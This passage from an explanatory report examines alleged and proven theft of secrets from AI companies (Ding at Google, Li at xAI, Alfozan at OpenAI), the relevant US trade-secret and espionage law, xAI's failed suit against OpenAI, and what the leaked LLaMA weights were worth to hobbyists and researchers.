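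xAI demanded the files back on the day of the discovery. It alleges that Li met its lawyers twice that week, with his own criminal defence lawyer present, admitted that he had taken files and covered his tracks, and gave them a handwritten statement. He then agreed to let specialists examine his devices and accounts. According to xAI, the password for the most important account was missing. The company says that he had changed it on the day of the demand, and that his lawyers replied that he did not remember the new one.

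Li said little in public at the time. He did not immediately respond to a request for comment from BNN Bloomberg (2025), which noted that OpenAI was not a defendant in the suit. At the first hearing, his lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a temporary order but objected that parts of it might violate Li's right under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution not to give evidence against himself. Li's silence reveals very little, because a lawyer would probably advise it whether a client was innocent or guilty.

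Judge Rita Lin signed the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), with changes, on 2 September 2025. She ordered Li to surrender his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that specialists could find and delete xAI's material. She also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion. If he refused any part of the order on Fifth Amendment grounds, both sides were to submit written arguments on the issue.

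The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025, the date of a hearing on whether to replace it with a longer one. Lin had found enough evidence for temporary measures, but had not found that Li stole trade secrets.

Nothing public shows that the files reached OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI separately and lost in June 2026 because it had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to steal anything, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, adds that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the stolen material.

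### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan is accused of planting a recording device rather than taking files. After five years at Meta, he joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on its platform for AI agents. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a security team found the device during a sweep of a conference room on 30 September 2026. Someone had plugged it into the back of a television and covered it with toilet paper. Executives often used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments.

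OpenAI concluded that the device had been in the conference room since about 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's 13 October press release. The room had no camera at the time. Cameras elsewhere in the offices recorded Alfozan about six times in September near the room, which he had no authority to use, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

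OpenAI then put a camera in the room. Prosecutors say it filmed Alfozan on 5 October coming in and looking behind the television, where the device had been. They also say he left a bag in another room at about that time, and that security staff found his wallet, identification and a second recorder in it.

Some of the alleged evidence comes from AI tools. The FBI says Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to research how to make and plant a recorder (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). Prosecutors allege he also asked a workplace tool where executives held their meetings. OpenAI says its own models helped it analyse the device and identify the employee who had planted it.

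The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Forlini considers his return to the room on 5 October a sign that security was still failing. That may be too harsh. OpenAI had installed the camera and was coordinating his dismissal with the FBI, so it may have wanted to see who came back. But OpenAI also said it had restricted his access to parts of the office before the arrest. If it had already done so by 5 October, the restriction did not keep him out of the most important room.

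Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. He is charged only with intercepting spoken communications, not with spying or trade-secret theft, and faces up to five years in prison. His lawyer had earlier said that he "came to the US with a dream" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*). The criminal complaint does not detail why he might have wanted the recordings.

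OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The statement is reassuring about the company's computers, but it does not cover conversations that a hidden microphone would pick up. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so an hour of discussion contains about 9,000 words, or roughly 50 kilobytes of text. That could easily contain the one kilobyte of useful information that Dean thought a spy needs each month.

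By mid-October, neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence that anything had leaked. But OpenAI said the device could transfer data in a way designed to evade monitoring, so removing it would not necessarily recover everything it had recorded.

### Access, motive and what raised the alarm

| | Ding, Google | Li, xAI | Alfozan, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Data-centre hardware and software, as his job required | Components of all the company's technology | An engineer's access, but no authority to use the room |
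| Apparent purpose | Building his own company in China | Helping a competitor, in xAI's view | Unknown |
| First alarm | Upload to a second personal account | Routine review of security logs | Physical search of the room |
| Further evidence | Public pitch in Beijing, then a search of his network history | Alleged admissions to xAI's lawyers | Alleged camera footage and a second recorder |

Stricter limits on access would have done little to stop Ding or Li, since both needed a lot of confidential material for their work. A company can let each engineer see only a small part of its secrets, but engineers then lose time asking for permission and are worse at finding faults in the whole system because they understand only their own part. xAI had about 20 engineers when Li joined, and a company that small can hardly divide its work this way.

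Good pay does not rule out theft either. If xAI's account is correct, Li copied its files on the day he finished collecting about $7 million. Rongshu offered Ding about $178,000 a year, plus a bonus and shares. The shares, and later the chance to run his own company, may have attracted him more than the salary did.

An employee's departure is an obvious time to check for theft. Ding made his last copy shortly before he resigned, and Li allegedly copied files three days before he gave notice. Prosecutors say Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, two weeks after he allegedly planted the recorder. A review of each departing employee's recent file transfers before their last day would probably have caught Li's alleged copying. It would have come too late to stop Ding's main uploads, which he had finished more than seven months before he resigned. It would have found nothing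 on Alfozan, because he allegedly used a recorder in a meeting room rather than transferring files from a work laptop.

Both Google and xAI also relied on signed statements. Ding declared that he had deleted everything, and Li certified that he had returned everything. xAI says that Li's certificate persuaded it to let him leave without further investigation. A signed statement helps a company in court because it makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. It does less to prevent theft, since an employee who intends to keep the files has little reason to refuse to sign.

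The same caution applies to the safeguards listed in the court papers. xAI's complaint mentions background checks, security training and encrypted devices, and the indictment of Ding has an even longer list for Google. The lists are there partly because the law requires the owner of a trade secret to have taken reasonable measures to protect it. They are much better evidence that the companies tried to protect their secrets than that the safeguards worked.

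In all three cases, the alleged method left evidence, either a log entry or a piece of hardware. An employee who memorises a recipe leaves neither, and asking a new recruit about one may be lawful. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin, in dismissing xAI's suit against OpenAI, held that asking a new recruit to talk about past work is different from encouraging theft.

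### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Ding is a Chinese national, and xAI says Li is too. Alfozan is Saudi. Their accusers gave these nationalities prominence. The Justice Department put "Chinese National" in the title of its release on Ding's arrest, and xAI mentioned Li's nationality and passport in the fourth paragraph of its complaint. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responded to Alfozan's arrest by saying that winning the race for superintelligence is a matter of national security.

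Many people in AI worry that such cases will make innocent colleagues suspects. A recent precedent is the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage that the Justice Department started in 2018. Several of its prosecutions of academics collapsed, and the department ended the programme in 2022 after critics said that it cast suspicion on people of Chinese origin.

Li's nationality seems to have little to do with the accusation. xAI suggested that foreign organisations could use the files, but it was most worried about OpenAI, an American competitor. An American engineer with the same job offer could have done everything xAI accuses Li of doing.

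Alfozan's foreign ties matter more, though their significance is disputed. Prosecutors alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. They also said that the Saudi government had paid for his wife and son's tickets, and that a Saudi military officer had rebooked the tickets after a cancellation. Alfozan's lawyer replied that the officer was related to Alfozan's wife by marriage and that she had left because of a visa problem.

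Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in custody on 19 October as a flight risk. The Saudi consulate had offered to cover his entire bail, which Tse compared to a blank cheque. On 24 November Tse reversed his decision and allowed Alfozan's release, saying, "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan stole trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was assuming, without support, that their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

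Alfozan was to put up half of the $1 million bond, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California until a court date in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Strong ties abroad are a fair reason to worry that a defendant will flee, but they don't show what a recorder was for, and public discussion of the case has often confused the two questions.

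People who favour closer screening can fairly reply that foreign governments recruit their own citizens abroad and can put pressure on relatives at home, which they cannot do with most Americans. Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that his product would help China to match the international level of computing power. A judge later set aside his espionage convictions, but the application still shows how a private venture can fit a state's plans. Companies may also avoid the subject for fear of seeming prejudiced, which would fit Aschenbrenner's account of how OpenAI's human resources staff received his memo.

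Three cases are far too few to show that foreign employees steal more often. American AI companies hire many researchers from abroad. If half of their engineers were foreign nationals, three cases picked at random would all involve foreigners one time in eight (0.5³). If two-thirds were, they all would about three times in ten. Investigators may also look harder at people with links to China or Saudi Arabia, which would produce more such cases even if everyone stole at the same rate.

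Screening by nationality would be a blunt tool even if the rates did differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company employs 1,000 people from a country it distrusts and 3,000 others. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of the first group would steal secrets and one in 10,000 of the second:

- Expected thieves in the first group: 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1
- Expected thieves in the second group: 3,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.3

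Excluding the first group would remove about 77% of the expected thieves (1 ÷ 1.3), but the company would also lose 999 people who would never have stolen anything. Some of them would join foreign competitors and take what they remember with them, so the policy could spread the methods it was supposed to protect.

Checks on conduct avoid much of this problem. None of the first alarms in the three cases depended on nationality, since a search for hidden devices or a review of file transfers works the same way for every employee. Google's restrictions on network access from China apply to any employee who travels there. Such checks will miss a patient spy who behaves normally for years, so a company with reason to fear one may also want to look into foreign jobs and financial ties, which it can ask all employees about. Ding, for example, was openly introducing himself to investors in Beijing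 as the head of another company while he still worked for Google.

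## What the courts have punished and what they have not

Linwei Ding is the only one of the accused engineers to have faced a jury. It convicted him on every count, but the judge later threw out half of the verdict. xAI's case against OpenAI ended before trial. Nobody is publicly known to have been charged over the leaked weights of NovelAI, LLaMA or Miqu.

### Two crimes and a civil claim

American law offers three main ways to pursue someone who takes a trade secret. Federal prosecutors can charge trade-secret theft, economic espionage or both, and the owner can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016.

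| | Trade-secret theft | Economic espionage | Civil claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Knowingly taking, copying or receiving a trade secret without permission | The same | Acquiring a trade secret improperly, or disclosing or using it without consent |
| State of mind | Intends someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and intends or knows that the owner will suffer | Intends or knows that a foreign government, or a body or agent of one, will benefit | Knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained the secret improperly |
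| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
| Maximum for a person | 10 years and $250,000 per count | 15 years and $5 million per count | Damages and court orders, but no prison |

*18 U.S.C. § 1832. Theft of trade secrets*, as reproduced by the University of Iowa, covers theft for the benefit of "anyone other than the owner". That includes the thief, so an engineer who copies files to start a company can be guilty without having a buyer. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, which is rarely hard to show for a large technology company.

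To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show a link to a foreign state, but they need not show an economic benefit or harm to the owner. The law's definition of a state's "instrumentality" covers any organisation or firm that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors, according to the Justice Department's *1128. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, an archived manual for prosecutors. A state university could therefore qualify, but a private start-up in Beijing normally would not.

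Neither crime requires the defendant to have used the secret or given it to anyone. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction, lists copying, downloading and uploading among the acts that count.

The civil claim has a lower standard of proof, but the owner has to show what each defendant did. If an engineer takes files to a new job, the former employer can sue the engineer for acquiring them. To also win against the new employer, the former employer must show that the new one acquired, disclosed or used the secret and knew, or should have known, where it came from.

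### Ding's trial

The FBI arrested Ding in March 2024, and the first indictment charged him only with trade-secret theft. In February 2025 prosecutors obtained a new indictment with 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of secrets.

Ding's lawyers asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the case, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the alleged theft and that Ding had never disclosed anything. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that Chhabria rejected both arguments because the espionage law requires neither foreign government involvement nor disclosure. He also read "benefit" broadly to include a reputational, strategic or tactical advantage.

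Chhabria, however, already thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to help China's government rather than profit from an opportunity it offered. He still accepted that one of the prosecutors' theories was enough to bring the charge, because an internal memo described plans to market Ding's company to public universities and city governments. At a hearing in April 2025, he had said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

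At the trial in January 2026, the defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, some carried no confidentiality notice, and patents had already made some of the information public. Prosecutors replied with expert witnesses, who said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that, in the prosecutors' timeline, Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail.

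Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that his client "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". This was a reason to doubt Ding's intent, but it was not a complete defence, because the crime is taking the secrets.

On 29 January the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. It had deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), or less than two minutes for each of the 105 documents in dispute. The defence later pointed out that the jury had not found 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets proven, which leaves 15, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). The convictions could still stand because each count covered a category of secrets and evidently did not depend on every document in it.

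In June, Chhabria rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. On 29 June he also refused to overturn the theft convictions or order a new trial. Companies may find this reassuring, because Google won protection for at least some of its documents despite the defence's complaints about access and labelling. But the rulings don't establish that a document open to 160,000 people qualifies as a trade secret, since the 15 that the jury accepted may have been open to fewer people.

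### Why the judge set aside the espionage counts

The argument over espionage was mostly about timing. Ding uploaded Google's documents between May 2022 and April 2023. The evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies came from September to December 2023, when he was seeking investors and applied to the talent programme in Shanghai. A defendant must have the required intent at the time of the crime, so prosecutors had to prove what Ding intended during the uploads with evidence that began about five months after they ended.

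Prosecutor Casey Boome argued that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. Chhabria thought it "too great a leap" to infer this from what Ding did later, though juries often make such inferences about intent, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The evidence from the period of the uploads pointed to a different motive. In his June order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and the company he was forming.

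The government also argued that Ding had committed the crime again in December 2023, when he downloaded the documents to his own laptop. By then he had approached state bodies, so the gap would disappear. Chhabria did not see how "moving the stuff he already stole to a different medium" could be another theft. The government has a reasonable answer, because the statute lists downloading separately from stealing, and a copy on a private laptop is harder for the owner to recover.

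Chhabria's other objection to the December theory was procedural. At a second hearing, in June, he told prosecutors that they had never argued to the jury that the December downloads were themselves thefts. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* quotes Fondo saying that they "could have cured it with a few sentences". This objection is harder to answer, because Ding's lawyers could not have defended him against an accusation that nobody made at the trial.

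Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. In the judge's view, even the evidence from late 2023 suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

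That last point is more debatable than the one about dates. A city that buys a powerful computing system benefits from the deal, even if the seller cares only about the money. Chhabria had accepted in 2025 that a plan to serve public bodies was enough to bring the charge, although he had to assume then that the allegations were true. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the ruling to a failure to prove that Ding was "working for China". That overstates what the law requires, since a thief who acts alone can be guilty of espionage if he knows a foreign government will benefit.

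Ding's clumsiness probably helped him. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) say they think a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. A disorganised thief is less likely to be carrying out a long-standing plan to help a state. However, a foreign government could benefit just as much from carelessly stolen secrets.

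FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, suggested in February that the jury's verdict might be a turning point. The August ruling instead fits the older pattern FDD described, in which prosecutors often do worse in cases of Chinese economic espionage than in similar cases because it is hard to prove an intent to benefit Beijing.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors could appeal against the acquittal, but had not said whether they would when The Next Web reported the ruling. The Next Web calls the standard for such an appeal demanding, but an appeals court would read the evidence in the light most favourable to prosecutors and restore the verdict if any rational jury could have reached it.

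### The sentence

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The prison term may be under a year because a theft conviction with a sentence of a year or more makes it much easier to deport a noncitizen.

Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports conflict on the size of the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000. Both are far below the maximum of $1.75 million for seven counts of theft.

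Ding's seven counts could in theory have meant 70 years in prison. Judges usually let sentences for closely related counts run at the same time, so the ten-year maximum for one count is a fairer comparison, and Ding received about a tenth of that.

Other sentences for trade-secret crimes vary widely:

- Anthony Levandowski, who took secrets about self-driving cars from Google before he joined Uber, received 18 months, a $95,000 fine and an order to pay $756,499 in restitution. The judge called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the Justice Department. President Donald Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he had gone to prison.
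- Chenguang Gong, who stole technology for detecting missile launches, received 46 months and a $100,000 fine, as the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* reports.
- Walter Liew, who sold the chemical company DuPont's method of making a white pigment to Chinese state-owned companies, received 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026).

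The long sentences went to the men whose crimes involved military technology or a foreign state. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an engineer who steals AI secrets for a private venture risks a year or two in prison, far less than the figures in press releases.

### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, a month after it sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. It accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". It had pointed instead to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time.

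xAI asked for another six months to strengthen its claims and failed to get them. The version it filed in March concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, xAI argued that OpenAI had a motive to seek secrets about Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It said OpenAI knew that its next update to ChatGPT "could not compete" on complex reasoning. It also said OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, a way of training models through trial and reward, which Li understood.

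Lin dismissed this version on 15 June and barred xAI from filing the claims again. She reasoned that asking candidates about their earlier work is routine and does not show that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential or that its engineers knew he might have done so. Bloomberg Law quotes her as writing that employers could otherwise face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

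An engineer who has trained a large model knows some things that belong to the former employer, such as an unpublished training recipe, and many that do not, such as how to recognise a failing training run. A new employer may hire the engineer for general skill and experience, but it becomes liable if it tries to obtain the recipe, or uses the recipe when it should know its source.

If the law made employers responsible for any confidential material their recruits brought with them, large companies could hardly hire from each other. Apple says OpenAI has employed about 400 of its former staff. If each recruit had a 1% chance of having kept a confidential file, the chance that at least one of the 400 did would be about 98% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰).

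The ruling leaves companies like xAI in a difficult position. A company that suspects a competitor cannot inspect the competitor's systems, and it normally cannot demand documents until its complaint survives a motion to dismiss. A careful recruiter who leaves no written trace may therefore never have to answer questions. But if eight departures were enough to obtain a competitor's documents, companies could use such lawsuits to learn each other's secrets or to frighten staff out of leaving.

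Lin's dismissal was not a finding that Li took nothing. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI's separate suit against Li was still pending in June, and he has denied wrongdoing.

Apple's July 2026 suit against OpenAI concerns hardware, because OpenAI is developing a consumer device. It also names OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Yew Tan, and an engineer, Chang Liu, both formerly of Apple. According to *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026), Apple alleges that Liu downloaded dozens of confidential files after leaving the company and that Tan asked applicants to bring prototypes to interviews. If Apple can prove this, it will have established improper conduct by people already working for OpenAI, which xAI's case lacked. Apple's claims against OpenAI as a whole are vaguer. In mid-July OpenAI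 said it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets" and was still reviewing the complaint. No court had ruled on the claims by then.

### Does the law deter?

Criminal cases are slow. Ding was sentenced more than four years after his first upload and 30 months after his arrest, and his appeal will take longer. This delay probably weakens the warning to other engineers, who may be working on quite different technology by then.

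The financial penalty is also modest. Restitution and the fine cost Ding between about $191,000 and $215,000, depending on which report of the fine is correct. That is 13 or 14 months' pay at the salary the Chinese company Rongshu had offered him. Ding also lost his job at Google and has a criminal record, and few large employers will trust him with confidential work again. For a well-paid engineer with a long career ahead, these consequences may be a stronger deterrent than a year in prison.

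Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence does. If that holds here, checking each employee's file transfers before they leave would deter more theft than a longer maximum sentence. Civil courts can also act much faster than criminal ones. Lin temporarily barred Li from working for a competitor about three weeks after xAI discovered the alleged copying. Li never joined OpenAI, so he seems to have lost the job within weeks because of the accusation, although no court had decided whether it was true.

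None of this has much force against people abroad. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so if Ding had caught his flight in January 2024, he might never have faced a jury. In the pigment case, Liew, who lived in California, was sentenced to 15 years. Prosecutors charged the alleged buyer, China's state-owned Pangang Group, in 2012, then spent years establishing that they had properly served the summons and that the company had no immunity as part of a foreign state. The company's trial began on 7 July 2026, and six days later the government permanently dropped the case without explaining why.

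The American government has begun to use sanctions where it cannot easily prosecute. According to Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About*, it first used them against trade-secret theft in February 2026, under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. On 19 October it sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, along with the investment firm MiraclePlus, two of its funds and a related business. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

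Sanctions are quicker because officials do not have to persuade a jury, but for the same reason they are weaker evidence of what happened. The government accuses the five organisations of taking part in or supporting the theft, but no court is known to have found that MiraclePlus did either. The penalty could hurt an investment firm that wants American money, but it would have little effect on a foreign intelligence service.

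One argument for keeping the remedies against employers fairly weak is that engineers who change jobs spread useful knowledge, found new companies and can leave a laboratory whose conduct worries them. California refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements, and many scholars credit this with helping Silicon Valley grow. Congress showed a similar concern in the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Under the Act, a judge may not stop someone from taking a job, and may restrict the work only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows.

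If methods matter as much as Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks, that protection has a drawback, because the rules that let honest engineers change jobs freely also make it hard to act against someone who has memorised a secret method and repeats it at the next job. Stronger remedies would probably catch a few more of these people, but they would also let every large laboratory threaten staff who want to leave.

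## What leaked and stolen material was worth to those who got it

Prosecutors do not have to show that a thief used a secret, so court records contain little about what the material was worth. What the recipients did with it is better evidence. If secrecy gives developers as little advantage as some people in AI believe, the recipients should have gained little. Meta's LLaMA is the easiest case to check because many people published what they made with it.

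### Models built on LLaMA

LLaMA could continue a piece of text but had no training in following instructions. On 13 March 2023, ten days after the leak, a group at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version that did follow them. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, describe how they made it:

1. They began with 175 instructions and answers that people had written.
2. They showed these to an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and had it write more in the same style. This produced 52,000 examples for under $500.
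3. They trained the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on those examples. It took three hours on eight data-centre processors and cost under $100.

Five student authors then did a blind comparison of answers from Alpaca and the OpenAI model. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and OpenAI's 89. The test was small, the judges had made Alpaca, and the requests were everyday tasks such as writing emails. Taori and colleagues also noticed that Alpaca made up facts, apparently more often than the OpenAI model did.

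The $600 figure leaves out the largest cost, which was training LLaMA itself. Three hours on eight processors is 24 processor-hours, at about $4 each. Meta's training run for the largest LLaMA took about 1.02 million processor-hours, which would cost roughly $4.3 million at the same price. Anyone who downloaded the leaked files got the result of that run for free.

A technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) soon made the extra training even cheaper. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to add to them. To save space, it stores the correction as two thin grids of numbers, which a program multiplies together to get a full-sized one:

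- A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers.
- A grid of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096 contain 65,536 numbers between them, or 256 times fewer.

Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate, used LoRA to repeat Alpaca's training within hours on a single gaming graphics card. The resulting model could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). A LoRA correction contains none of Meta's weights, so people could share it freely, and anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could apply it.

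Other groups followed within weeks. Vicuna, by researchers from several universities, cost about $300 to train on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Koala, from Berkeley, cost about $100. In a test, human judges preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time.

It is hard to tell which projects needed the leak, because the leaked files were identical to the official ones and a finished model doesn't show which copy it was built from. The Stanford group probably had official access, since it kept to Meta's ban on commercial use and asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. The university teams behind Vicuna and Koala were the kind of applicants Meta wanted to approve. Most hobbyists were not, so the leak mattered more to them.

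### The "no moat" memo and Llama 2

The best-known assessment of this activity is a leaked Google memo. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, circulated it inside the company in early April 2023 and argued in it that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage, or "moat", according to Fortune (2023). An anonymous person shared the memo on a public chat server, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the text on 4 May. In *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) introduced the memo by saying that they disagreed with it.

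Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. He said much of this work built on Meta's leaked weights. He expected customers to stop paying for restricted models once free ones were about as good. He also thought secrecy was already failing, because Google's researchers regularly left for competitors and took what they knew. He advised Google to publish the weights of some small models.

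He considered Meta, whose model had leaked, the "one clear winner", because volunteers were improving its design for free and it could put their improvements into its own products. Meta seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since in July 2023 it released a successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download and nearly all companies could use commercially. The leaked files then lost most of their value, having given people without official access a head start of about four and a half months.

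Sernau was right that hobbyists could improve a good model cheaply, but he underestimated how much they depended on whoever had paid for it. His $100 covered only the extra training. He also relied on early tests that flattered the small models. (He called Vicuna's method "suspect", because another AI model had judged the answers.)

Later measurements did not support Sernau's claim that the best open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". In August 2026 SemiAnalysis compared old models on a combined score from four tests, setting the best result of each period at 100. The largest Llama 2 scored 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models closed that gap only in July 2024, with Meta's Llama 3.1, more than a year after Sernau's memo. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2023 that he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions.

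Tatsunori Hashimoto, who helped create Alpaca, was also more cautious than Sernau. He told The Stanford Daily that he did not expect the work to change the dynamics between companies, and so far he seems to have been closer to the truth. The leak was valuable to researchers and hobbyists, who could now study and alter a capable model, but there is little sign that it helped one large company overtake another.

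### Misuse predicted and misuse found

The leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law wrote to Meta in June 2023 that they expected people to use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations. Their example was a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT refused to write but LLaMA wrote.

The misuse of LLaMA that the senators could document was mild by comparison. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. The senators also noted that Stanford had taken Alpaca's public demo offline over false and troubling answers. Taori and colleagues cited hosting costs and weak content filters, and said the demo had mostly served its purpose.

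No well-known crime or attack has yet clearly depended on the leaked copies of LLaMA or Miqu. The effect of the NovelAI theft is less clear. The senators pointed out that people had used Stable Diffusion, the open model that NovelAI built on, to make pornographic fakes of real people. Hobbyists merged NovelAI's weights into many other Stable Diffusion models, so some of those probably produced such images too, but nobody has measured what the stolen weights added.

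This record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A person who receives a fraudulent email cannot tell which model wrote it, and no company keeps a log of what people do with a model on their own computers. Stanford added a hidden statistical mark to the text that Alpaca's demo produced so that others could recognise it, but someone running a private copy can leave the mark out.

Criminals had alternatives, which is the more convincing reason to think the harm was small. The senators' own letter describes people using ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware and financial fraud, and from July 2023 anyone could download Llama 2. A leaked model adds little if its users could get something similar elsewhere. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model far more capable than any other available.

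### Ding's designs

According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and make it less reliant on Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors also told the jury that Linwei Ding had undercut a decade of Google's work. These are estimates of the designs' value to Google, and a thief may be able to use only a small part of the designs.

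Ding told investors several times that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the Justice Department. He also claimed to be one of ten people in the world who could replicate it, Bloomberg Law reports.

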